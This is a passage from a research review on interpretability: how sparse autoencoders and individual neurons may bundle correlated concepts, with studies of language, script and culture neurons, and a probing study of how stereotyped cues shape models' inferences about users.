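Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption. They nest small sets of latents inside larger ones and require each set to rebuild the activation on its own. If the smallest set contains "Russian city" but not "Moscow", the "Russian city" latent has to be active on Moscow texts, because nothing else in the set can cover them. But the smallest sets are in effect very narrow SAEs, so they hedge more.

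*Feature Hedging* proposes balancing absorption against hedging. Absorption subtracts the specific feature from what the general latent reads, while hedging adds it, so the two errors can cancel if training gives the inner sets the right weight. In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner set gave a nearly perfect result. In Gemma 2 2B, the best setting on several benchmarks gave each set about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one.

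The cancellation was incomplete when the three specific features appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the cases where the general one was present, because no single weight suited all of them. Even the best weight left slight hedging of the most common feature and slight absorption of the rarest. Real concepts probably differ in frequency far more than these three features did.

Spurious concept removal, the benchmark closest to the problem of bundling, also gave a different result from the others. Researchers train a classifier on data in which two properties always go together, such as profession and gender, then check whether ablating a few latents stops the classifier from using the unwanted one. SAEs scored better on this test with heavier weights on the inner sets, and Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain why.

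### Larger tests with known features

With real models, it is hard to tell whether the SAE or the benchmark is at fault for such a disagreement. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that researchers can check a benchmark against an SAE's true quality only on synthetic data. For this check, it uses a much larger artificial model from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026).

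That model has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, so the features have to overlap. About two-thirds of them belong to hierarchies, like "golden retriever", "dog" and "animal", and the model also adds weak correlations between features. On average, 34 features are active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, and none recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered them best, though they rebuilt the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs rebuilt the activations well by exploiting the accidental overlap between features, without learning the features themselves.

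An SAE with 4,096 latents can't give each of 16,384 features its own latent, so some failure was inevitable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because SAEs for language models are probably too narrow as well. The test is otherwise easy, because each feature is a fixed direction and the features add up, which is the case SAEs are designed for. An SAE that mixes features here will probably mix them in a real model too.

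In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculated when an SAE should merge a group of related concepts. They also call this absorption, but in their sense specific concepts collapse into one shared direction, which is closer to bundling than to the missed cases described above. Suppose vodka, borscht and the Kremlin each have a direction made of a shared "Russia" part and a separate part of length α. A text mentions k of them, and each active latent adds a penalty of λ.

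If the SAE uses a latent for each concept, the rebuilt activation is perfect and the cost is λk. If it uses only a "Russia" latent, it pays λ once but loses the separate parts, which adds a squared error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper when

λ > α² · k / (k − 1)

The threshold is 2α² for two concepts and approaches α² as the number of concepts grows. Merging is therefore more likely when the sparsity penalty is high, when the concepts differ little, and when a text mentions several of them together. The last condition matters for cultural cues because a text about Russian food is likely to name more than one dish.

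This formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, but those tests compared the losses of the two options directly, so they mainly confirm the algebra. When the researchers trained real SAEs on the synthetic data, the switch came close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the SAEs kept a general latent alongside specific ones.

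They then looked at SAEs for a small language model, Pythia-160m, using families of words such as types of fruit. On held-out families, the relation between general and specific directions followed the predicted ordering, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. Randomly regrouped families did not show the same pattern. However, they developed this measure after finding that family size dominated the one they had planned to use, and they did not match the random groups on every other factor that might matter, such as word frequency.

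Synthetic tests use no language model, but another control is to apply the tool to a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes, SAEs and other methods can produce plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics appeared to show emotional responses in a dead salmon.

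A randomly initialised network still passes on information about which words are in the text, so words that often appear together produce correlated activations. A researcher who finds a "Russian" latent that responds to vodka could therefore train the same kind of SAE on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If a similar latent appears there, the original latent is poor evidence that the model learned to connect vodka with Russia.

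### The model's own neurons

Another way to rule out errors by the SAE is to study neurons, which are part of the model. If a single neuron responds to both Russia and vodka, the combination can't have come from an SAE.

For several years, most researchers thought that neurons were too mixed to study directly. They usually blamed superposition, although *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is something researchers observe and superposition is only one explanation for it. Neurons could also be polysemantic if a model kept its concepts on perfectly separate directions that didn't line up with individual neurons.

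In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the early evidence. The essay gives preliminary results for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two studies used different models, tools and criteria, so the difference doesn't show how much neurons themselves have changed.

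Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then extends to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns might conclude that the neuron combined two unrelated things.

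The two explanations predict that different kinds of concepts will share a neuron. Under superposition, a model with too few neurons puts unrelated concepts in the same one because they rarely interfere, so knowing one of a neuron's concepts tells us little about the others. Under recursive generalization, the concepts are related in a way we can trace. Cammarata found support for the second explanation in an image-recognition network trained at different sizes. The smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

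Cammarata traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Goh and colleagues on CLIP, a model trained on images and text. That paper also described "region neurons", which responded to several kinds of cue for a part of the world, including place names and architecture.

Other work in 2026 also supports studying neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can describe a model's computations with about as few neurons as SAE latents. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. They report three main results:

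- Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error (its loss) by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons had a single role in the model's computations, or one role that mattered far more than the others.
- A short description of a neuron was enough for another model to distinguish text that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. These seemingly unrelated questions share the output "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper.

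### Why a clean neuron can still be bundled

The surveys classify a neuron as clean if the things it responds to are related, but a bundled detector also combines related things. Cammarata gives the example of a Titanic neuron that responds weakly to voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the era. Likewise, a Donald Trump neuron responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. These weak responses are evidence against the idea that models combine concepts arbitrarily. They are also evidence for bundling, because a steam engine is correlated with the Titanic but is a different thing.

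The other results leave the same gap. Shone and Dunlap counted pairs of unrelated concepts, so their 1% would not include a neuron that wrote "Russia" and "vodka" together. Tigges and colleagues report 95% accuracy from comparisons with random text. A description that mentions only the Titanic could do well on that test even if the neuron also responded to every other steamship, because random text rarely mentions steamships. Detecting bundling would require comparison texts about other ships of the period.

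Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can depend on what we count as one concept. If we label the Titanic neuron "early twentieth-century sea travel", all of its responses may fit that one concept. The label affects what we should expect from an intervention, even though the neuron behaves the same way under any label. Someone who ablates the neuron to stop a model from discussing the Titanic needs to know that it also responds to steam engines.

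How much the offshoots matter depends partly on their strength. A neuron always writes the same vector, multiplied by its activation (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). If a mention of a steam engine activates the Titanic neuron a tenth as strongly as a mention of the Titanic does, the neuron pushes the model in the same direction, but only a tenth as hard.

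The ablation result suggests that weak activations usually have little effect on the model's predictions. But it is an average over ordinary text, and a change in the model's judgement about one person's nationality would hardly affect that average. The experiment also ranked neurons against each other on each token, so a neuron that was weakly active compared with its own usual level could still rank among the strongest. The experiment therefore may not have removed all the offshoots.

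A Titanic neuron's response to steam engines could also be sound inference, because mentions of steam engines make it more likely that the Titanic will come up. The neuron would be bundling the two if it still responded to steam engines after the passage had made clear that it was about a different ship. Even then, the model as a whole might distinguish them, because other neurons could respond to steam engines alone and later layers could combine the signals.

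With these reservations, I'd say the surveys make it more likely that some bundling belongs to the models themselves.

The combinations appear in the model's own units, and Cammarata's account of how neurons grow explains why related concepts would end up together. That account also resembles hedging, since a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, much as a narrow SAE has one latent for several correlated features. The concepts can separate in a larger network or a wider SAE. The next section covers neurons for languages and cultures, which are a more direct test of whether this happens with national and cultural cues.

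The surveys are about neurons, however, and many SAEs read the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors's reasons are that the residual stream needs compression much more and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, neurons can be fairly clean while an SAE on the residual stream still has to separate overlapping concepts and can still make the errors described above.

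The neuron results also may not generalise far. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the ablation test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining a single token could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each has a short description.

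The reply also found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models can look more selective than they are. The model sorts tokens before sending them to a group of neurons, so each neuron receives only some kinds of text. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the sorting depends much less on what the token is. The study tested only how many neurons a model needs and left Cammarata's 90% figure for a later labelling study.

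testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a more general objection: the results depend on which texts the researchers sampled. The post suggests trying gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. For bundling, the most useful additions would be ordinary texts with unusual combinations of cues, such as a history of steam engines that never involves an ocean liner, or a Norwegian's account of a vodka tasting.

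## Detectors for languages and for the cultures that go with them

Clean detectors are easier to find for languages than for cultures. Nearly every word of a text indicates its language, and researchers can translate a text to change its language while keeping the content the same. People often write about a culture in its own language, so a neuron that responds to the language can look like one that responds to the culture.

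### Finding language neurons by entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the method that many later studies build on. They gave each model 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and recorded how often each neuron was active, meaning that its value was above zero. If pₖ is the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron is active, its score is

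qₖ = pₖ / Σ pⱼ

LAPE = −Σ qₖ log qₖ

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated in one or two languages and high when it is spread evenly across languages. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| Neuron | Active on Russian | Active on French | Active on English | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 3% | 3% | 0.37 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 50% | 1.09 |
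| C | 0.6% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.37 |

Neuron A looks like a Russian neuron, while B's entropy is close to 1.10, the maximum for three languages. Neuron C has the same entropy as A but is almost never active. Tang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and, to exclude neurons like C, also required each one to be active on a large share of tokens in at least one language. For the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the required share was 51.5%.

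This threshold also removes some possible bundling. A neuron that passes it probably responds to something present throughout the text, such as its language or alphabet, because no single topic takes up half the tokens in an encyclopedia. Without the threshold, neuron C might be a detector for Moscow, since Russian and French Wikipedia differ in their topics as well as their language.

Tang and colleagues then set the selected neurons to zero in the 70-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

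| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | Japanese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

The model did worst in each language when that language's own neurons were off, but it also did worse when a related language's neurons were off. Turning off the Spanish neurons harmed its French almost as much as turning off the French ones. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons. Tang and colleagues think this is because the two languages share some characters.

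### Language, language family or script

A neuron's entropy depends on which languages the researcher compares. Suppose neuron A is also active on 55% of Ukrainian tokens and 50% of Bulgarian ones. Adding those two languages to the comparison raises its entropy from 0.37 to 1.23, and it now looks like a detector for Slavic languages or Cyrillic letters.

*Language Arithmetics* (2025) applied the entropy method to 21 languages in Llama 3.1 and found that Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three-quarters of the total for each language. In a comparison that included Danish but not Swedish, all 290 could be mistaken for neurons specific to Danish.

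Most Hindi text is in the Devanagari script, so a neuron that responds to it could be following the letters, the language or both. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) separated the two by using software to rewrite Hindi and other languages in Latin letters. They selected language neurons and latents for each version, then divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap would be 1 if the units followed the language alone, but it was typically below 0.3, and the overlap with English units was close to zero. Llama and Gemma models with 8 and 9 billion parameters showed the same split between scripts, even though they could translate the rewritten text fairly well.

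Shuffling the words in each sentence made much less difference. For Chinese, Japanese, Thai and other languages with distinctive scripts, the units for normal text and the units for shuffled text often overlapped by more than 0.7. The units therefore seem to depend on letters and words far more than on grammar.

By the definition used here, a "Hindi" neuron that switches off when the same sentence is written in Latin letters is bundling Hindi with Devanagari, because the words alone are enough to identify the language. If a researcher instead labeled the neuron "Hindi in Devanagari", its responses would be correct. One of Tang and colleagues' examples fits this narrower kind of label. When they turned off the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model could still write Chinese, but it answered a question in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English.

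The rewriting experiment may exaggerate the role of script. Software spells Hindi in Latin letters differently from the way people type it, so the models' training data may have contained little text like this. Some of the change in units could come from the unfamiliar spelling rather than the change of script.

### Language latents

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for latents that respond to one language. They used translations of the same sentences into ten languages, which removes the differences in topic between Wikipedias. Their measure of how monolingual a latent is for language L is

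ν = (mean activation on L) − (average of the mean activations on the other languages)

For most languages, one latent scored far above the rest. But the measure hardly penalises a latent that two languages share. A latent with a mean activation of 9 on both French and Spanish and 0 on the other eight languages scores 9 − 9/9 = 8 for French, compared with 9 for an equally strong latent that responds only to French. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, Deng and colleagues found that the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish.

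To test what the latents do, they removed the directions of a language's top two latents from the activation x. For each direction d of length 1, this means

x′ = x − (d · x) d

Deng and colleagues removed a language's latents by deleting everything along each latent's direction d, including anything other latents contributed there. The model's prediction error rose much more on texts in the target language than on other texts. However, removing the French latents also raised the error on Spanish texts in some layers, while the error on Japanese texts barely changed. Deng and colleagues attribute the effect on Spanish to a latent it shares with French.

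In some layers, removing both French latents at once damaged French more than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. This would make sense if the two latents share some information, so that each can partly compensate for the loss of the other.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the latents follow single words or the surrounding text. They wrote sentences that ended in a noun and replaced the noun with its translation into another language. A French noun activated the Spanish latent more after a Spanish sentence than on its own, and activated the French latent less. This is a fault if the latent is meant to detect the language of each word, but reasonable if it detects the language of the whole text. Korean nouns showed a smaller shift than French ones. They suggest that this is because French is more similar to Spanish, and the shared alphabet could also explain it.

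### Subtracting language from culture

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, extended the entropy method to cultures. They assembled 69 datasets with 85.2 million tokens covering six cultures, each paired with a language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. The datasets include proverbs, poetry, survey responses, social norms and dialects.

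Their method has three steps:

1. Run the entropy method on Wikipedia text and label the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language neurons.
2. Run it again on the cultural texts, with cultures in place of languages, and label the lowest 1% as culture neurons.
3. Remove a culture's language neurons from its culture neurons. The rest are "pure" culture neurons.

Across four models, an average of 56.7% of culture neurons were pure. Namazifard and Galke then set groups of neurons to zero and measured perplexity on held-out cultural texts. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it rises when a model predicts a text less well. In Llama 3.1 8B, turning off pure culture neurons had about 76.3% of the effect of turning off all culture neurons. Perplexity on texts from other cultures barely changed, and turning off random neurons had almost no effect.

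Namazifard and Galke conclude that models store much of their cultural knowledge separately from language. Their experiment shows that the neurons matter for particular groups of texts, but it doesn't establish how much of the information they carry is cultural.

One problem with the cut-off is that neurons just either side of it may have almost identical entropy. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 of these neurons, so the lowest 1% contains about 4,588, and the neuron ranked 4,589th counts as unrelated to language. Tang and colleagues raised the cut-off to as much as 10% for French and found that the damage was still mainly to French and Spanish. This suggests that many neurons outside the lowest 1% are also tied to language.

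The two selections also used different kinds of text, an encyclopedia and a collection of poems, proverbs and survey statements, which would probably produce different lists even if both selections were measuring language. A useful control would be to repeat the second step with text that has little cultural content, such as software manuals in the six languages. If about half of the neurons selected with the manuals also remained after the subtraction, the 56.7% figure would be weak evidence about culture.

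A more serious problem is that many of the cultural texts seem to be in the language of the culture they represent. For example, one of the German statements, adapted from a survey, is "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("Family is important in my life"). People in any of the six cultures might agree with this, so the language is the clearest sign that it is German. Russian is also the only Slavic language in the set and the only one written in Cyrillic, so a neuron for Cyrillic letters that narrowly missed the language cut-off would count as a pure Russian culture neuron.

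Perplexity alone can't show whether a neuron detects a language or the culture that goes with it. If turning off a neuron makes a Russian proverb harder to predict, the model may have lost the proverb, the grammar or the spelling. Perplexity can even fall when a model loses a language. Verma and colleagues took neurons tied to Hindi in its native script and replaced their activity with their average activity on English text. In a small Llama model, perplexity fell to 31% of its original value, but the model had switched to English in its outputs. In a larger one, perplexity rose to almost eight times its original value.

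A stronger design would vary language and culture separately, using texts about Russian culture in English and texts about English culture in Russian. A culture neuron should respond to the culture a text describes, whichever language the text is in. Researchers could then turn the neuron off and ask the model questions about Russian culture in English, so that a loss of Russian grammar would not affect the score.

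Namazifard and Galke also found no pure culture neurons shared by all six cultures, but their method could hardly have found any. It selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and a neuron that responds equally to all six cultures has the highest possible entropy.

### Keeping the language fixed

*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) objects that counting the tokens that activate a neuron is better suited to finding neurons for languages than for cultures. Every token in a Russian text is Russian, but only a few tokens in a story about a Russian wedding may concern Russian culture. Counting tokens, especially with a high threshold, can therefore miss neurons for particular customs and favour neurons for properties of the whole text.

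Their alternative scores a neuron by its contribution to a correct answer:

score = activation × (change in the answer's probability per unit of activation)

Each neuron's score approximates how far the probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. The multiple-choice questions cover everyday life in 16 countries and are all in English, so the language is the same for every culture. Yamamoto and colleagues also subtracted each neuron's score on a version with the answer choices but no question, which reduces the influence of neurons that only help with the format.

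Every question names a country, so a neuron that just responds to the name could score highly. To find such neurons, Yamamoto and colleagues wrote short passages that require no cultural knowledge. In one, a man applies for internships in two countries and hears back from only one, and the model has to say where he went. They excluded the 1% of neurons that contributed most to these answers.

The entropy method would have missed one group among the remaining neurons, which helped with many cultures. This group made up fewer than 1% of all neurons, but turning it off lowered scores on cultural tests by up to 30% and had little effect on most general language tests. Yamamoto and colleagues had selected the neurons using questions about food, work and sport, but the effect extended to questions about education, family and holidays. Turning off neurons for one culture also harmed the model's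 knowledge of related cultures.

These neurons were mainly in the early and middle layers, whereas Namazifard and Galke found their culture neurons mainly in the upper layers. *Language Arithmetics* reports that language neurons in Llama 3.1 are also concentrated in the upper layers. The difference could come from the methods or the models, but we would also expect it if many of Namazifard and Galke's culture neurons still respond to the language of the text.

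Yamamoto and colleagues control for language and, to a large extent, for country names, but not for stereotypes. A neuron can help answer a question about the most common food or sport in a country by linking the country to its typical answer. The tests don't address whether the same neuron would wrongly apply that answer to someone from that country who doesn't fit it.

### Latents that survive paraphrase

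In *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026) argue that latents can separate cultural knowledge from surface words better than neurons can. They selected latents for 14 cultures using two scores. The first is the measure from Deng and colleagues, applied to cultures instead of languages. The second is a latent's mean activation on questions that name the culture minus its mean on the same questions without the name.

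They then rewrote each item in five ways. The top latents for different versions of a statement overlapped more than those for unrelated statements about different cultures. They also compared questions with fill-in-the-blank sentences. In the early layers, the format mattered more than the culture, but from about layer 19 the culture mattered more. In the final layers, the overlap between the two formats was about 0.25 for the same culture and less than 0.10 for different cultures. Two lists of five latents have an overlap of 0.25 when they share two latents, because together they contain eight different latents.

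The latents clearly still respond when the wording changes, but the published examples of the rewrites all keep the country's name. One rewrite only changes "famous" to "renowned" in "What is the most famous traditional sport in China?", so a latent that detects only the word "China" would pass the test. The second score even favours such a latent, because the country's name is what differs between the two sets of questions. A stricter paraphrase would replace "China" with a description, such as "the country whose capital is Beijing".

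The ablation result has the same weakness. Removing ten latents at layer 23 of Gemma 2 9B reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions from about 0.57 to 0.31, while removing random latents made little difference. With four options, as in the published example, guessing would score 0.25. But a model that could not identify the country in the question would also have to guess, even if its knowledge of every country were intact. The internship passages from Yamamoto and colleagues could distinguish a loss of knowledge from a failure to identify the country. If accuracy on them also fell sharply, the latents would be encoding the name of the country.

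Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their texts are mostly in English and that surveys of social values give a simplified picture of a culture. However, the English texts prevent a latent for the Russian or Chinese language from being mistaken for a cultural one.

### Selecting latents by country

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, selected latents by mutual information, which measures how much a latent's activity A reduces uncertainty about the country C:

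I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) log [P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c))]

Suppose a vodka latent is active on 80% of statements about Russia and 10% of an equal number of statements about other countries. Its mutual information with the Russia label is about 0.40 bits, while a latent that identified the statements about Russia perfectly would have 1 bit. The vodka latent would therefore rank highly even though it doesn't represent Russia.

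Mutual information is above zero whenever a latent's activity is correlated with the country, whatever the reason for the correlation. A positive value therefore doesn't show whether the latent is responding to a defining feature of the country, good evidence for it, or a stereotype.

The study used 4,334 statements about 22 countries. About half came from an existing collection in which every statement names its country. GPT-4.1 wrote the rest, with instructions to leave out names and avoid clichés. With the existing collection alone, 14.11% of the selected latents in Gemma 2 2B were in the model's first layer, where they probably responded to the names. Adding the new statements reduced that share to 0.17%.

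The new statements therefore removed most of one surface cue. But without the names, a latent can only identify a country through its food, customs, institutions and other associations, so controlling for surface words can push the selection towards latents that respond to those associations. The instruction to avoid clichés helps, but the new statements still reflect what another language model associates with each country.

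Automated descriptions of the selected latents in Gemma 2 9B show what this produces:

- Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share a latent for olives and olive oil.
- A latent for tea is active for 18 of the 22 countries, most strongly for England, China and Turkey.
- Egypt and Turkey share a latent for Islam.
- The latents most distinctive of Russia in the later layers concern sanctions and international relations, while those for France and Italy concern food and culture.

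Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the Russian result reflects how the training data present Russia. The statements used to select latents may also have contributed, because other latents might have ranked highly with a different set.

Khanuja and colleagues combine the selected latents into one direction for each country, weighting each latent by how much more active it is for that country than for the others. The resulting direction can bundle several cues even if each latent responds to only one. For example, if the direction for Greece includes an olive oil latent, a detector based on it will respond to olive oil even in a text about Spain. Khanuja and colleagues warn that steering a model too strongly with such a direction could produce caricatures.

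### When only the language of the question changes

The studies of neurons and latents suggest that language and culture are at least partly separate inside models, but the models' answers suggest that the two are closely connected. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice that contained no cultural information, on subjects such as health, business and education. They gave each request to five models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, and collected ten answers each time.

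Researchers translated the answers into English and had another model assign each one to a culture: Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. It assigned most answers to the culture associated with the language of the question. Since the questions had the same meaning in every language, the language must have affected the answers.

The size of the effect is less certain. The judge had to choose one of six cultures, even when an answer had no cultural content. Unusual phrasing in the translations could also have revealed the original language. Translating some English answers into Hindi and back before judging them would show how much the phrasing matters.

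A second experiment doesn't use the judge. Jain and Chopra translated more than 750 factual questions about 29 regions and gave them to Qwen3-14B. Accuracy differed significantly between languages, and the pattern depended on which region the question was about. As a control, they added random strings to the questions, and the choice of string made no significant difference.

Asking a model a question in a particular language doesn't always produce an answer that fits the local culture. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o described pumpkins as orange when asked in Japanese, although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. It answered "green" when the question mentioned Japan. In their main test, seven models chose between a local answer and another one, such as a Turkish or an American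 name. The models usually gave fewer local answers when the question was in the local language alone than when it was in English and began by stating where the user lived.

Adding one culturally specific word (the name of a local dish, currency, city or cultural object) to the local-language question closed much of the gap. For Russia, the gap in Gemma 2 9B fell from 39 percentage points to about 10. A single cue can therefore have much of the effect of directly stating where someone lives. But the published figures combine the four kinds of word, so they don't show whether a dish has as much influence as a city, which is much better evidence of location.

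Using the language as a cue may be sound. Most people who ask for advice in Hindi probably have some connection to India, and advice about Indian banks may be useful to them. The same reasoning works less well for Russian, since someone in Almaty who asks in Russian about savings accounts needs to know about banks in Kazakhstan.

### How separate neurons can produce mixed answers

Separate neurons don't have to be independent. Suppose a model has one neuron for the Russian language and another for Russian culture, and the culture neuron's activity is

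culture = (cultural words) + 0.4 × (language neuron)

A question written in Russian about savings accounts contains no cultural words, but the language neuron has an activity of 1, which gives the culture neuron an activity of 0.4. That could be enough to bring Russian banks into the answer. If a researcher sets the culture neuron to zero, the banks disappear and the model still writes good Russian. This ablation shows that the model can use the language without the culture neuron, but not that the culture neuron's activity is independent of the language.

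In this example, the culture neuron bundles language with culture only if the contribution of 0.4 remains after the user says they live in Kazakhstan. If other neurons cancel it at that point, the model has made a reasonable inference and then corrected it.

Mixed answers could also arise without any culture neuron that responds to language, because the language of a question may affect which stored facts a model can retrieve. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on mythology and found that the better language for questions depended on the culture. English worked better for Greek and Egyptian myths, by 0.24 and 0.18, while Chinese and Finnish worked slightly better for their own myths. The study links this to the language in which people mainly document each tradition today.

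Failures on differently worded versions of a question tended to coincide within one language, but failures in English and in the local language did not. The study concludes that the two languages draw on partly different subsets of the same internal representation. On this account, a model can answer differently in Finnish and English because it draws on different knowledge in each, even if its detector for Finnish culture is equally active in both.

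The entropy method also makes language and culture look more separate than they are, because it picks out only the most selective 1% of neurons. It gives little information about how the other 99% combine the two. Even within the selected group, Namazifard and Galke's figures imply that about 43% of the culture neurons were also language neurons.

The experiment proposed earlier for vodka could help to distinguish these explanations. A researcher would ask one of Jain and Chopra's questions in Russian while holding the Russian culture neurons at the values they had for the English version. If the answer still refers to Russia, the language affected it through other neurons or by changing which facts the model could retrieve.

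## How stereotyped cues change a model's picture of its user

Cues other than the language of a question can also affect how a model treats a user. Someone who asks what to eat with miso soup hasn't stated their race, but a model may answer as if they had. Researchers call this implicit personalization. It can help, for example when a model correctly infers that a user is a child, but a model that relies on stereotypes will misjudge people who don't fit them.

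### Training on statements and testing on cues

An "Asian user" probe trained on conversations about miso soup may learn only to detect mentions of the soup. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, avoided this problem by training their probes only on greetings. In some greetings the user stated their identity, for example by introducing themselves as an Asian woman, and in the others they gave no information about themselves. No greeting mentioned food or hobbies, so if a probe responds to miso soup, the link must come from the model's activations rather than the probe's training examples.

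The study covered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, with 13 groups across four attributes:

- **Age:** child, teenager, adult, older adult
- **Gender:** female, male, non-binary
- **Race:** Asian, Black, Hispanic, White
- **Socio-economic status:** high, low

After each greeting, the researchers added "I think the race of this user is", or its equivalent for another attribute, to lead the model to predict a group. They trained probes on the resulting activations to choose between the groups and a "no information" option. By the middle layers, the probes classified the greetings perfectly, though the greetings came from a few dozen templates and were all very similar.

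They then built 14,000 conversations from templates. Each began with a greeting, followed by six requests for advice about a food, drink, hobby or character trait. The 404 group-related items include both stereotypes and actual preferences, and most came from 141 social science articles. The researchers found no such items for non-binary people.

| Greeting | Topics | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
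| No information | Neutral | 250 |
| No information | Associated with one group | 3,000 (250 for each of 12 groups) |
| States a group | Neutral | 3,250 (250 for each of 13 groups) |
| States a group | Associated with a different group | 7,500 (250 for each of 30 pairs) |

Besides using probes, the researchers recorded which group the model gave the highest probability as the completion of the added sentence. They also asked the model direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and gave it indirect prompts, such as a request for a story about a festival from the user's culture.

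### When cues replace or contradict a statement

The models mostly retained users' stated identities through six rounds of neutral topics. Llama's probes still identified the stated group in at least 91% of conversations for every attribute. OLMo's gender probe fell to 44%, but OLMo still ranked the stated gender as most likely in 90% of conversations, so the probe seems to have stopped detecting information that the model still had.

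When users discussed only neutral topics and gave no information about themselves, the correct label was "no information". OLMo's probes mostly output this label, as did Llama's for every attribute except age. Gemma's probes did not, and after six rounds its age probe classified every user as a child and its gender probe assigned a gender to about 96% of users. Liking bread and films doesn't suggest that a user is a child, so these are probably errors by probes trained only on short greetings.

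The table therefore compares how often the probe chose the associated group after neutral topics and after stereotyped ones.

| Topics associated with | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 7% → 99% | 0% → 25% | 0% → 0% |
| Hispanic people | 0% → 89% | 0% → 54% | 0% → 5% |
| Black people | 28% → 87% | 0% → 13% | 0% → 0% |
| White people | 8% → 26% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Women | 36% → 93% | 0% → 20% | 0% → 0% |
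| Men | 61% → 72% | 0% → 11% | 2% → 11% |

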